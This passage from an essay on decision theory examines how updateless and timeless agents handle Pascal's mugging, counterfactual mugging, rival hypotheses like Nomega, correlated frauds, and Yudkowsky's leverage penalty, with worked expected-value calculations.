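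Making whatever turns out to matter has a value of (1/2 × 100) + (1/2 × 90) = 95 under the prior. Always making rainbows has a value of 50, and always making puppies has a value of 45. The agent therefore acts on what it learns, as we would want.

Demski then supposes that each set of values applies to both worlds, so if rainbows are what matters, rainbows in the puppy world count too. He calls such hypotheses "nosy neighbors". Always making rainbows now has a value of 1/2 × (100 + 100) = 100, while acting on what the agent learns is still worth 95. The agent therefore makes rainbows even after it discovers that puppies are what matters. Making rainbows in the puppy world loses 90 under the puppy hypothesis and gains 100 under the rainbow hypothesis, which the agent has ruled out. Since p and q are equal, the gain outweighs the loss. If the rainbow hypothesis had a prior weight of only one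 in a million, those rainbows would have to be worth about 90 million for the agent to make them.

Demski admits that such hypotheses may not make sense. But he thinks it is hard to keep nonsense out of a broad prior without learning, and the mathematics doesn't rule them out.

### How detailed evidence affects the threshold

Suppose the agent values every dollar equally, and its prior gives a probability of one half to a stranger asking it for $100. There is also a world with a prior weight of 10^-12, in which no stranger asks but somebody rewards the agent if it would have paid. This is about the weight that a complexity prior gives to a 40-bit description. When the stranger asks, the reward has to exceed

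(0.5 × $100) / 10^-12 = $50 trillion

for the agent to pay. This may seem reassuringly large, though it is nothing next to 3^^^3.

The threshold falls if the agent has seen more. Suppose the stranger first tosses a fair coin 29 times in front of the agent. Any particular sequence of heads and tails has a prior weight of 1/2 × 2^-29, or about 10^-9. If the improbable world rewards the agent for paying after exactly the sequence it has just seen, then p is about 10^-9, and the reward only has to exceed

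(10^-9 × $100) / 10^-12 = $100,000.

The agent will still lose the same $100, but a policy's value includes that loss only in proportion to the prior probability of the observation, which was extremely low. Each further toss halves p and leaves q unchanged, so evidence that is irrelevant to the reward makes the ruled-out world *more* influential. The exact arrangement of clouds this morning, or the words of a particular conversation, also had a tiny prior probability, so an updateless agent gives little weight to the cost of any act that it would perform only after such an observation.

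William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* contains a well-known case in which a tiny p has this effect. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death if it takes that box, and Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left if and only if the simulation took Right. Her error rate is one in a trillion trillion. The agent can see the bomb and knows from a note that she predicted it would take Right.

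An FDT agent nevertheless takes Left, and so does a UDT agent, if the simulation saw what the agent now sees. An agent whose policy is to take Left even when it sees a bomb saves $100 almost every time and burns to death with a probability of 10^-24. This policy scores better unless avoiding the fire is worth more than $100 / 10^-24 = $10^26. The probability of seeing the bomb depends on the policy here, so one can't fix the groups of worlds in advance, but the comparison has the same form. MacAskill considers taking Left a clear mistake, because the agent knows it will burn and could save its life for $100.

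*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* replies that an agent that takes Left will almost never see a bomb, because the predictor foresees the choice and leaves Left empty in all but one of a trillion trillion cases. The post quotes a commenter, Vaniver, who compares the objection to pointing at plane crash victims when almost everyone who flies lands safely.

The reply has some force in MacAskill's case, where the worlds the agent has ruled out are the common ones. It has less force for an agent that pays the stranger because of an improbable world. That agent is a thousand times more likely to end up paying $100 after the 29 tosses (probability 10^-9) than to end up in the world with the reward (probability 10^-12). The agent will probably never see that exact sequence, but if the stranger comes at all, the agent will see *some* sequence, and there might be an improbable world with a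 reward for paying after that one too.

### Rewards for a general disposition

The low threshold of $100,000 depends on the improbable world rewarding the agent for what it would do after one exact sequence. It would be more natural for somebody to reward a general disposition, such as paying strangers who ask for money. To have that disposition, the agent would have to pay after every sequence, not just the one it happens to have seen.

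There are 2^29 possible sequences, or about 537 million. Paying after each one costs $100 at a prior weight of about 10^-9. These costs add up to 0.5 × $100 = $50, the same as with no tosses, so the reward must again exceed $50 trillion. If the disposition would also cost the agent $100 a day for the next 10,000 days, the threshold rises to $500 quadrillion. An agent that considers the sequences separately gets the same result, because paying after each one would require a separate reward of about $100,000, and half a billion of those total $50 trillion.

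The improbable world could avoid these costs by rewarding payment only after the exact sequence, but it would then need a longer description, which lowers its weight under a complexity prior. A typical sequence of 29 tosses takes about 29 bits to specify, so a world that singles it out has its weight divided by 2^29. Since p has also fallen by a factor of 2^29, the ratio p/q is the same as before the tosses, and the threshold returns to about $50 trillion. An unusual sequence such as 29 heads takes fewer bits to specify, but a complexity prior also gives considerable weight to worlds with two-headed coins, so p is much larger than one in a billion for that sequence.

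Demski touches on this trade-off in a footnote to one of his comments. A hypothesis about beings who reward behavior in many worlds, not just on Earth, needs no extra description to pick out Earth. The coin calculation suggests that this saving is offset by what the agent must give up, because it has to behave as the beings want in every situation the reward covers. Detailed evidence therefore makes much less difference than the $100,000 figure suggests, at least with a complexity prior. A different prior might give substantial weight to worlds that single out exact observations, in which case the low threshold would still apply. With either prior, the reward in a ruled-out world can still be large enough to decide what the agent does.

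### Three ways for an improbable hypothesis to dominate

A UDT agent also faces the original Pascal's mugging, in which nothing the agent has seen contradicts the world with the prize. Updatelessness does not contribute to this problem. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky attributes it to combining conventional decision theory with conventional epistemology, and Hiller and Hasan look for a solution within classical decision theory.

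A commenter on Demski's post used a case of this kind to ask whether UDT has a special problem. An ordinary agent might have a high prior for a God who never intervenes on Earth but rewards people after death for not eating apples. It would then avoid apples all its life. The commenter asked how this differs from an updateless agent obeying somebody in a ruled-out world.

The inequality gives part of the answer. The world with the apple-hating God is one in which the agent observes just what it observes now, so its weight q is part of p. Dividing both sides of qG > pc by p gives

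(q/p) × G > c,

and q/p is simply the updated probability of the God's existence. An updateful agent and a UDT agent therefore make the same choice. If the agent then watches a coin toss that has nothing to do with the God, p and q both halve and the threshold stays the same. If it sees something that the hypothesis makes unlikely, q falls faster than p and the threshold rises. If the evidence contradicts the hypothesis outright, only the updateful agent can always forget about it.

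Demski replied that the problem is significantly worse for UDT, because an updateful agent has several remedies. Evidence can lower the probability of a strange hypothesis, a simplicity prior may penalize it from the start, and people can correct the agent's estimates of the value of its options. He argued that none of these helps with a ruled-out world, whose influence depends only on its prior weight, and that simplicity priors give no particular reason to expect that weight to be small. This seems right for hypotheses that evidence can test. But the hypothesis of a God who rewards people after death predicts the same observations as an ordinary world, so evidence cannot help an updateful agent there either, and it has to rely on its prior much as a UDT agent would.

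An improbable hypothesis can also dominate the agent's decision because it describes a world with very many copies of the agent, even if each copy gains little. Suppose paying the stranger $100 gains the agent nothing in ordinary worlds, but in a world with a prior weight of 10^-12, every copy of the agent faces the same request and makes a net gain of $1 by paying. If the agent cares about the total gain across copies and ordinary worlds have a weight of one half, it will pay if the improbable world contains more than 50 trillion copies, because the same reasoning produces all of their choices. *Another attempt to explain UDT* says, "You're all your copies at once." Stuart Armstrong's *Anthropic Decision Theory* develops an approach to problems about numbers of observers, and he describes this approach as the anthropic version of UDT.

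Original TDT maximizes expected utility, as the conventional theories do, so it is vulnerable to large prizes in worlds that the agent's evidence allows. It is also vulnerable to large numbers of copies, because it counts the effects of the agent's choice on all of them. A causal decision theorist counts only what her own act brings about, so the copies' gains don't add up for her. The number of copies affects her only if she thinks a world is more probable if it contains more observers. An evidential decision theorist counts the copies' gains if she takes her own choice as evidence of theirs.

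But because original TDT updates, a reward in a ruled-out world has no influence on it, however large the reward is.

| Source of the improbable gain | Causal, updateful | TDT (original) | UDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vast prize in a world the evidence allows | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |
| A reward in a ruled-out world | Safe | Safe | Vulnerable |
| A world with very many copies of the agent | Vulnerable only if more observers make a world more probable | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |

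Whether ruled-out worlds affect a TDT agent's choice depends on when it chooses. Before the stranger appears, the agent has not yet ruled out the world with the reward, and it gives that world the same weight q that a UDT agent does. If it can bind itself at that point to pay if asked, and the person in the other world would reward it for being bound, it binds itself whenever qG is larger than pc. After the stranger asks, it would rather keep its $100, but it has already committed to paying.

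## Do opposite improbable hypotheses cancel out?

When the stranger asked for $100, the agent paid because it would be rewarded for paying in a single improbable world. But a being who rewards refusal is just as easy to imagine as one who rewards payment. If the two rewards are equally likely and equally large, their effects on the decision cancel, and the agent can decide based on the $100 alone.

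### From many gods to many muggers

This reply comes from the *many-gods objection* to Pascal's Wager. Pascal considered only a God who rewards belief, but there might instead be a god who rewards disbelief or the followers of some other religion. Hiller and Hasan, who cite the philosophers Cargile (1966) and Hacking (1972) on this objection, adapt it to Pascal's mugging.

When the rewards are infinite, the objection works even if the rival god is very improbable. Suppose the god who rewards belief has a probability of one in ten, and the god who rewards disbelief has a probability of one in a trillion. Both choices still have infinite expected utility, so the argument for belief fails. If each god instead offers 10^18 happy days, belief is worth an expected 10^17 days and disbelief only a million. A rival can cancel a finite offer only if its probability multiplied by its reward is nearly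 the same.

Hiller and Hasan argue that the rivals in Pascal's mugging do meet this condition. In their dialogue, a stranger points to the mugger's colleagues and asks how anyone knows that they are working together. One of them might give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days *because* he turned the mugger down. The mugger calls this outlandish, but he has already insisted that everything metaphysically possible should have a probability above zero.

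Pascal first suggests that all such events are equally unlikely, because probabilities reach some lower limit. The stranger rejects this, since some of the events combine others and must be less likely than their parts. He asks only that each unlikely outcome of paying have a counterpart among the unlikely outcomes of refusing, with the same probability and the same value. For example, the wallet might grow wings and land in a sink. It is more likely to land in the mugger's sink if Pascal hands it over, and in Pascal's own sink if he keeps it, by about the same amount. The mugger tricked Pascal by mentioning only one of the two sets of strange outcomes. Both sets have the same total value, so Pascal can leave them out.

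Small probabilities still count unless opposite ones cancel them out. Pascal shouldn't ignore the slight risk that driving his car worsens climate change, because driving is more likely to make the world worse than better. He also shouldn't ignore the danger that the mugger will knock him out, even though it can be divided into an attack 10 seconds and one quadrillionth of a second from now, another a quadrillionth of a second later, and so on. Stepping back makes each of these attacks less likely without making a matching set of attacks more likely. This symmetry test therefore handles divided risks better than a numerical cutoff does.

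### What an actual offer changes

The mugger objects that he is present and has given his word, while the generous colleagues are purely speculative. If his word is any evidence that he will do what he says, the two hypotheses are no longer symmetric.

Hiller and Hasan answer with Bayes' theorem. A being who could create quadrillions of happy days would be unlikely to want a wallet, whereas an ordinary man who wants money might well claim to have magical powers. Hearing the claim should therefore lower Pascal's confidence that the man has them.

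That may be right, but Pascal's decision depends on the difference between his chance of bliss if he pays and his chance of bliss if he refuses. An offer can lower both chances and still pull them apart. Suppose that before anyone speaks, Pascal gives a probability of 10^-16 to the man having such powers, and thinks that if he has them he is as likely to reward refusal as payment. The offer sounds so much like a fraud that the probability falls to 10^-18. But if the man does have powers, his saying that he rewards payment is some evidence that he does. Say that Pascal now thinks such a being would reward payment with a probability of 60% and refusal with a probability of 40%. The difference in his chance of bliss is then

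(0.6 − 0.4) × 10^-18 = 2 × 10^-19.

If he is offered 10^18 happy days, paying gains him a fifth of a day on average, which is less than the one day his wallet is worth. If he is offered 10^19, paying gains him two days on average, so he should pay.

To avoid this, Pascal has to believe that the offer tells him nothing about which choice such a being would reward. Hiller and Hasan's Pascal says the bliss seems just as likely whether or not he gives up the wallet, but it is hard to see why he should think so. People who state terms keep them more often than they do the exact opposite. Beings from the Seventh Dimension may be less reliable, but Pascal would need them to be exactly as likely to reverse their terms as to keep them. The stranger admits that if the two sides don't balance, "then maybe he should take your offer." Hiller and Hasan also note that Yudkowsky denied in his original post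 that rival possibilities solve the problem.

### Omega and Nomega

An updateless agent also has to consider rivals to Omega that it will never hear from. Before the agent has any evidence, the Omega of the counterfactual mugging is only one of many possible beings. In *The counterfactual anti-mugging*, a comment on Nesov's original post, the LessWrong user Caspian introduced another, No-mega (also spelled Nomega by later commenters).

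Nomega is as trustworthy as Omega and predicts just as well. It works out what the agent would have done if Omega had asked it for $100 and it had never met Nomega. If the agent would have refused, Nomega gives it $10,000. Nomega doesn't toss a coin or ask for anything.

Let m be the prior weight of worlds in which Omega plays its game, and n the weight of worlds in which Nomega appears. The agent's gains and losses are then as follows:

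| World | Prior weight | Policy of paying Omega | Policy of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omega, coin lands heads | m/2 | +$10,000 | $0 |
| Omega, coin lands tails | m/2 | −$100 | $0 |
| Nomega | n | $0 | +$10,000 |

Paying is worth (m/2 × 10,000) − (m/2 × 100) = 4,950m, and refusing is worth 10,000n. A UDT agent therefore pays only if m is more than about 2.02 times n. If the two beings are equally likely and there are no other possibilities, refusing is worth $5,000 and paying is worth $2,475.

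Caspian asked about a magic box that releases Nomega with probability p and Omega otherwise. By the same calculation, an agent that can commit itself before opening the box should commit to paying only if p is below about 0.33. (A commenter who worked this out got 9/29, or about 0.31, by entering the $100 as if it were $1,000.)

Omega's disadvantage comes mostly from the coin, because Omega pays only half the time. If Nomega also tossed a coin and paid only on heads, the agent would pay Omega whenever m exceeded about 1.01 times n.

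An updateful agent that meets Omega can ignore Nomega, but a UDT agent can't, because its policy for this situation also affects what it gets in Nomega's world. For the same reason, it can't ignore heads after seeing tails. One commenter argued that Omega should still outweigh Nomega, because an agent is much more likely to see Omega than to see Omega while Nomega is also watching. But Nomega doesn't need to be in the same world as Omega. A participant in the thread conceded that they had assumed a response to Omega matters only where Omega exists.

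The same discussion produced Metanomega, who rewards agents that *would* have paid Omega. If Metanomega and Nomega each offer $10,000 and are equally likely, they cancel and leave Omega's offer to decide. Giving Metanomega a weight of k, the agent pays when

4,950m > 10,000 × (n − k).

The difference between n and k therefore has to be less than about half of m. Suppose Omega has a weight of 10^-12 and Nomega a weight of 10^-9, while Metanomega is 0.1% less likely than Nomega. The difference is then 10^-12, which is more than half of m, so the agent refuses, even though Omega is the only one of the three it has met.

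A complexity prior gives some reason to weight Omega above Nomega. A full description of Nomega has to specify what Nomega predicts, so it includes both Omega's request and the reward for refusing it. If this takes two extra bits, Omega is four times as likely as Nomega, and the agent pays. But Nomega might offer a larger reward. If its description were 100 bits longer than Omega's, it would have to offer about $6 × 10^33 to change the agent's decision, and 3^^^3 is far larger and takes few bits to write down. Other rival hypotheses don't need a description of Omega at all. For example, Demski's lizards reward the general habit of updating.

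### Can a thought experiment leave Nomega out?

Some people think bringing in Nomega misses the point of the counterfactual mugging. A commenter in the anti-mugging thread said it had "the ring of Just Cheating", because one could as easily invent a being who kills an agent's family unless the agent is an "Alphabetic Decision Theorist". The commenter credited Yudkowsky with pointing out that a UDT agent still wins if it knows about Nomega, but admitted having no formal way to tell legitimate decision problems from illegitimate ones.

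The August 2009 post *Don't be Pathologically Mugged* raises the same difficulty. In its example, Omega gives the agent a series of standard puzzles and secretly offers an enormous bonus for answering all of them irrationally. An agent that would have failed on purpose if it had known about the bonus doesn't get it. Any method of deciding that tends to win this game would tend to lose ordinary ones. The post gives no precise way to separate such cases from Newcomb's problem and other strange but reasonable ones. One commenter replied that the being in the example "is not Omega", because Omega by definition doesn't mislead agents about their payoffs, and that a demigod with secret bonuses should have a different name.

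This excludes a deceptive Omega but not Nomega. Omega can be honest about its own game even though the agent might have met Nomega instead. To exclude Nomega, one has to stipulate something about the agent's prior.

One commenter on *Does UDT *really* get counter-factually mugged?* makes such a stipulation by saying they would change the thought experiment whenever remote possibilities interfere. Another relied on the agent's own prior instead, writing that a real agent would presumably have a broad one, and would pay because muggers are more likely to exist than anti-muggers. Muggers may not be more likely, and nobody in the discussion estimated either probability. The post's author added that other probabilities matter too.

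The post's own question was why an agent that updates on meeting Omega should not update on the coin too. With only Omega and Nomega in the prior, the answer matters, because the choice depends on what the agent treats as settled:

| What the agent treats as settled | Value of paying | Value of refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4,950m | 10,000n | Pays if m is above 2.02n |
| Omega is playing | $4,950 | $0 | Pays |
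| Omega is playing and the coin landed tails | −$100 | $0 | Refuses |

Taken literally, UDT belongs in the first row, since it doesn't update on anything, but the familiar claim that UDT pays comes from the second. In Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging*, the agent learned about the game only after the coin had landed, and it never knew about Omega without also knowing about the coin. So the second row can't be defended by saying that the agent should judge by what it knew just before the toss.

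Demski makes a related point in a footnote to *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*. In the story, the coin came up tails, so anyone applying UDT has to construct a prior in which it might have come up heads. Demski calls turning a described problem into a sensible prior "extremely important and worth studying".

A LessWrong user called MBlume had asked where the agent's probabilities should come from in *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009). MBlume replaced the coin with an urn that holds either a red or a blue marble. If the marble is red, Omega gives the agent 1,000 units of utility, provided the agent would have given up 1,000 had it been blue. If r is the probability of red, agreeing to pay is worth

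1,000r − 1,000 × (1 − r),

which is positive whenever r is above one half. The agent has studied the marble for much of its life, and its estimate of r has risen and fallen. Omega now shows it the past prices of a prediction market on the color. Which estimate should it use?

One commenter said to use the agent's current beliefs. But once Omega has announced that the marble is blue, r is zero, so the agent will never pay. Another commenter said that looking at the urn after Omega's announcement doesn't count, which allows the agent to pay but doesn't settle how much of the earlier evidence counts. MBlume's version has no Nomega, but the difficulty is the same because the answer depends on where the agent stops taking in information.

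### How exact the balance has to be

If the agent treats nothing as settled, its choice depends on how its prior divides weight among hypothetical beings. A commenter on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* suggested that strange worlds might offset one another, and was right that rewards for an act matter only if they outweigh the penalties for it. But when the payoffs are vast, even a small imbalance between them can decide the agent's choice.

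The mugger's promise of 10^18 happy days had an expected value of 100 days to Bostrom's Pascal. Suppose a rival would give him the same number of days for refusing, but is 1% less likely to exist. The rival cancels 99 of the 100 days, and the remaining day is exactly what the wallet is worth. Pascal can therefore keep his wallet as long as the two probabilities differ by less than 1%. If both beings offer a million times as much, the probabilities have to match to within one part in a hundred million. In general, paying is better when the relative difference between them is more than

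c / (q × G),

where c is the cost of paying, q is the probability that payment earns the reward, and G is the size of the reward. This limit approaches zero as G grows, so if there is any difference at all in favor of the mugger, some offer is large enough to exploit it. For rewards in ruled-out worlds, a UDT agent also multiplies c by the prior weight of what it has observed, which makes the limit stricter still.

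A complexity prior doesn't provide anything like this precision. Adding a short instruction can turn a program that rewards an act into one that rewards its opposite, so their weights can't be very far apart. But if that instruction takes one extra bit, the second program has half the weight of the first, and half the expected reward remains. Half of a reward of 3^^^3 is still more than enough to determine what the agent does.

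Hiller and Hasan allow that some of the strange possibilities may be objectively more likely than others, but they claim that Pascal, from his own position, has no reason to expect more from one side than from the other. An agent that has no idea which side is favored might reasonably treat the imbalance as zero on average. This only works while the agent knows nothing relevant, because a stated offer, or a slightly shorter description of one hypothesis, gives it a reason to favor one side.

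A further problem is that when there are infinitely many hypotheses, whether they cancel out can depend on how they are paired. Hiller and Hasan let Pascal cancel two series of possibilities by pairing their members one to one. Suppose infinitely many possible beings reward payment, each adding one happy day to the expected value of paying, and infinitely many do the same for refusal. If Pascal pairs the first with the first, the second with the second and so on, nothing remains. But if he pairs the second being who rewards payment with the first who rewards refusal, the third with the second and so on, one being who rewards payment is left over, and paying is better by a day. The total on each side is infinite, and subtracting one infinite total from another has no definite answer. De Blanc's proof that expected utilities fail to converge suggests that an agent with unbounded utility will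 regularly face this problem. Pairing each being with its mirror image seems the natural choice, but they cancel only if the weights in each pair match.

Suppose somebody designed a prior in which every being in a ruled-out world who rewards an act has a mirror image of equal weight who rewards the opposite. If the sums converge, the ruled-out worlds contribute nothing to the comparison between policies, so the agent can ignore the lizards and do what its evidence recommends. But Omega's mirror image also cancels the $10,000 that Omega would have paid on heads, so in the counterfactual mugging the agent keeps its $100, just as an updateful agent does.

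## Does it help to count everyone who reasons the same way?

Canceling a mugger's offer requires a rival being with almost exactly the right weight, but another reply relies only on ordinary frauds. When a timeless or updateless agent decides to pay a mugger, everyone who reasons the same way also pays, just as the twins made the same decision, and nearly all of them are facing frauds. Their combined losses might outweigh the harm prevented by paying the rare real mugger.

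### A policy for everyone who meets a mugger

A commenter on the forum post *Pascal’s Mugging, Finite or Unbounded Resources?* worked through this reply. Suppose N people exist, where N might be 3^^^^3. The commenter assigned a probability of 10^-20 to someone having power over about N people and using it to make such threats, and a probability of 10^-6 to a random person falsely claiming to be such a mugger. Assume that each mugger asks one person for $5, and that a real one spares everybody if paid.

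If everyone pays, about N × 10^-6 people lose $5 each to frauds. If everyone refuses, the expected number of victims is N × 10^-20. Writing v for the dollar value of protecting one victim, paying is the better policy when

N × 10^-20 × v > N × 10^-6 × $5.

N cancels, which leaves v > $5 × 10^14, or $500 trillion. That is several times the world's annual output, and the commenter doubted that anything a mugger could do to a person would matter that much. Naming a bigger number doesn't help the mugger, because a bigger population also contains more people who hand $5 to frauds.

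The result holds even if only some people reason as the agent does. If a fraction f of the population does, the agent's choice determines what that fraction of the fraud victims do. A real mugger who picks people at random also meets one of these reasoners with probability f, so f cancels too. But if real muggers can recognize such reasoners and approach only them, while frauds still choose at random, the threshold falls to $5 × 10^14 × f. If one person in a billion reasons like the agent, paying is then worthwhile when a life is worth more than $500,000.

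The commenter liked that the calculation used no probability as small as 1/3^^^^3, but suspected that one was hidden in it. It appears when the calculation is done from one person's point of view. A random person has a 10^-6 chance of meeting a fraud and a 10^-20 × 1/N chance of meeting the real mugger. Someone who has met a mugger should therefore assign a probability of about 10^-14 / N to his being real. With N lives at stake, paying saves an expected 10^-14 lives, which is worth $5 only if a life is worth more than $5 × 10^14.

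A causal decision theorist who thinks she is equally likely to be any of the N people has the same threshold, so she also refuses. Both agents refuse because frauds far outnumber real muggers. Counting correlated decisions lets a UDT agent take the frauds into account without asking which of the N people it is.

### When the victims are somewhere else

The post's author replied that the mugger can get around this by threatening people who will never meet a mugger themselves. If M people might be asked for money and N other people are under threat, paying is better when

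N × 10^-20 × v > M × 10^-6 × $5.

Suppose M is the 8 billion people on Earth, and the N victims live in a computer where nobody asks anybody for $5. If everyone on Earth pays, the frauds collect only $40,000 in total. If a life is valued at $10 million, paying is the better policy once N is above 4 × 10^17, and the mugger can easily name a larger number.

The mugger in Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* already makes a threat of this kind, since his victims would exist only inside a simulation. For N to cancel, about one in a million of those people would have to meet false muggers of their own before they die. The mugger could also threaten or reward just one person. Bostrom's mugger offered all the happy days to Pascal, and a commenter on Yudkowsky's later post *Pascal's Muggle* suggested a single moment of pleasure 3^^^3 times as intense as a normal one. These offers have enormous stakes but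 don't require an enormous population in which other people lose money.

### Christiano's mistaken decision-makers

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has given a reason to expect large stakes and large losses to go together. He gave it in a discussion with Soares that followed his results on the inconsistency of unbounded utilities.

People already argue that the future could contain 10^100 people whose existence depends on a few events in our time. Christiano thinks the same kind of argument could easily persuade someone that the welfare of 3^^^3 people depends on a few pivotal events. But a universe that big would plausibly contain about 3^^^3 people who come to believe this mistakenly, whom Christiano calls "dreamers". Some would be wrong about the universe, and others would be right that a pivotal event exists but wrong that they are taking part in it.

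The dreamers make real sacrifices for their belief. Suppose that one in a million of a universe's N people believes that he or she is pivotal and spends $1,000 on it. Together they spend N × $0.001. Suppose also that there is a 10^-12 chance that the pivotal event is real and that the money spent on it improves the result, by an amount worth b to each of the N people. Acting on the belief is then a good policy when

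N × 10^-12 × b > N × $0.001,

which means that b has to exceed $1 billion per person, whatever N is.

Evidence can lower this threshold. If anyone at the real event would certainly have evidence as good as the agent's, and only one person in 10^15 has such evidence by mistake, the dreamers' losses are a billion times smaller and b only has to exceed $1. Christiano concludes that the chance of being pivotal should dominate an agent's decisions only when the agent has ordinary evidence that the present is pivotal.

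The argument assumes that whatever has moral value comes with people making decisions, which Christiano finds plausible but not obvious. More exactly, the number of mistaken decision-makers has to grow at least as fast as the value at stake. If a universe of N people had only about √N dreamers, their losses would grow more slowly than the stakes, and a large enough universe would again dominate.

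The assumption seems reasonable if the value lies in lives like ours, since people who live such lives make choices and sometimes overestimate their own importance. It fails for an agent that values paperclips, because paperclips don't make decisions. A LessWrong commenter made the same objection to an earlier proposal of Hanson's by imagining "glargs", objects that have moral worth but can't decide anything. The assumption also fails if most of the N people live happily without suspecting that they are pivotal.

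### Matching losses in ruled-out worlds

A further difficulty arises when the reward is in a world that the agent's observations have ruled out. Nobody in that world observes what the agent has observed. If no stranger asks for $100 there, for example, nobody loses $100 to a stranger. More people in that world therefore increase the reward without adding any losses.

Suppose the ruled-out world has a weight of 10^-12, and each of its N inhabitants receives $1 if the agent would pay the stranger. If the agent values everybody's dollars equally and loses only its own $100, it pays once N is above 50 trillion, the same threshold as for copies of itself.

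The matching losses would have to come from other large worlds in which strangers do ask for money. Christiano's reason for including such worlds is that if some decisions can affect 3^^^3 people, there can also be 3^^^3 people in normal situations making their own correlated decisions, even about sandwiches. The stakes of everyday choices are then just as enormous.

Say the agent's prior also gives a weight of 10^-10 to an ordinary world of N people, in which one in a million meets a stranger, pays $100 and gets nothing back. Ignoring the much smaller losses in small worlds, the agent compares

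- the gain in the ruled-out world: N × 10^-12 × $1
- the loss in the large ordinary world: N × 10^-10 × 10^-6 × $100 = N × 10^-14 × $1.

N cancels, so the agent pays if the reward is more than one cent per inhabitant. It still pays for a reward of $1, even though the world has been ruled out. Making the ruled-out world larger no longer helps, as long as the prior contains an equally large ordinary world that isn't much less probable.

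A complexity prior gives some support for this. Describing N people living ordinary lives should take fewer bits than describing N people plus a being who rewards them for what an agent in another world would have done. But comparing description lengths doesn't limit the reward *per person*. If each inhabitant can receive 3^^^3 happy days, the ruled-out world still determines what the agent does.

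### The leverage penalty

An agent could build the factor of 1/N into its probabilities from the start instead of counting frauds. This is the *leverage penalty*, which Yudkowsky developed in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013) from Hanson's suggestion. In a simple version, given in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Pascal's Mugging*, the probability that someone has the power to affect 10^n people is roughly 1 in 10^n. A mugger who threatens ten times as many people is then a tenth as credible, so the expected value of paying him stays the same.

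Hanson justifies the penalty by arguing that very few people can be in a unique position to affect very many others. Yudkowsky makes this more precise by supposing that at most ten people can share responsibility for an event, and that at most ten events can settle any one person's fate. A randomly chosen agent then has at most a 100/X chance of being responsible for the fate of X people.

The penalty isn't enough by itself. If the agent gives a probability of exactly 1/3^^^3 to saving 3^^^3 people, then paying $5 saves one life on average, which is a bargain. There are also infinitely many such hypotheses, about saving 3^^^3 people, 3^^^3 + 1 people and so on, each of which adds one expected life to a sum that never converges. Yudkowsky therefore combines the leverage penalty with the complexity prior. A hypothesis that takes K bits to describe and lets the agent save n people has a probability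 of about 2^-K / n. It contributes

(2^-K / n) × n = 2^-K

expected lives. The complexity weights add up to no more than one, so the sum converges.

An updateless agent needs to be careful about using this penalty as well as counting everyone who reasons alike. In the first calculation, N canceled because the agent counted the losses of all the fraud victims. If it also divides the probability of a real mugger by N, it should pay only when

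10^-20 × v > N × 10^-6 × $5,

and in a large universe it would refuse even if nearly all muggers were real. A UDT agent's prior gives weights to worlds and doesn't say which person in them the agent will turn out to be, so the improbability of being the one pivotal person has no separate place in it.

A commenter on *Pascal's Muggle* asked what the leverage penalty implies for bystanders. They have no leverage while they only watch the mugger and his victim, so they seem able to believe the mugger, but the commenter asked whether they would have to stop believing him if they stepped forward to help. The commenter answered with a lottery on an enormous planet. In a scaled-down version, 10^15 people enter, one wins, and a billion others meet pranksters who pose as lottery officials to steal their ID cards. The winner should hand over her card only if the prize is worth at least a billion times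 what she would lose to a thief. Everyone watching would give the official the same odds of being genuine. This supports counting frauds over penalizing a hypothesis for making one particular person important.

Hanson commented that Yudkowsky had understood his suggestion and that the penalty seemed to deal with the basic problem, though he expected people to find more cases that cause problems for it. Paperclips are one such case, because they make no decisions. Yudkowsky had tried to cover such things by counting every node in a graph of causes and effects, since few nodes can have a unique influence on a great many others. This would work for large numbers of paperclips, but a single very intense pleasure might still escape the penalty unless its intensity also required many nodes.

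*Pascal’s Mugging, Finite or Unbounded Resources?* proposes a different penalty, on the size of the mugger's home world. The post argues that a world of size n has a complexity of about n, even when the number n has a short description, because a program has to keep track of everything in that world. It starts with a prior proportional to 1/n, to represent ignorance of the world's scale. A world of size n could simulate universes of about n different sizes, so the chance that it would simulate one of exactly our size is about 1/n. Multiplying the two gives a prior proportional to 1/n^2, which falls faster than the mugger's threats can grow.

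A commenter objected that a short program can produce vast and complicated output, such as the first 3^^^^3 digits of pi. The objection is correct for a complexity prior, so the post's argument requires a prior that penalizes memory use instead, a remedy Yudkowsky called a hack in 2007.

### Pascal's Muggle

An extreme penalty may prevent an agent from believing what it sees. In Yudkowsky's story, a mugger offers to save a googolplex of lives (10 to the power of a googol, where a googol is 10^100) for $5. The agent thinks the chance of being able to help so many people is about one in a googolplex, so it refuses. The mugger then tears open the sky and shows himself at a console with a button that will save everyone. The agent still refuses, because overcoming its prior would take about a googol bits of evidence, far more than its senses could ever receive, and the chance that its brain is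 malfunctioning will always be greater than one in a googolplex. Yudkowsky calls this agent Pascal's Muggle.

A few days later, a physicist shows the same agent some simple equations for dark energy that fit petabytes of telescope data. The equations imply that our descendants could create a googolplex of people, which would give people on Earth enormous leverage over the future. The agent rejects the equations because they would make its own actions too important. This is the more worrying half of the story, because the agent is now rejecting good science.

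The penalty doesn't cause this problem with smaller numbers. Suppose the hundred billion humans who have ever lived are responsible for about 10^80 future centuries of life. Yudkowsky puts the prior probability of being in that position at around 10^-68, which takes about 226 bits of evidence to overcome. Our eyes send the brain about a million bits per second, so looking around a room provides enough evidence if only people on Earth have experiences like ours.

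Yudkowsky considers two ways for the agent to respond when the sky opens. The first is to keep the tiny prior but update it. If the agent thought there was less than a one-in-a-billion chance of seeing such a thing, its probability that the mugger can save 3^^^3 people might rise from 1/3^^^3 to 10^9 / 3^^^3. The agent still thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying, but paying now saves an expected billion lives, so it hands over the $5. It would do the same if he had offered to save 3^^^4 people. If the mugger's story also carried a complexity penalty of 20 bits, the expected number of lives saved would fall to about 950.

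A UDT agent reaches the same decision without updating. The prior probability that the sky would open was about 10^-9, so the agent counts the $5 it would lose after the sky opens as only $5 × 10^-9. It weighs this against the one expected life from the world where the mugger is honest, so the ratio is again a billion lives for $5.

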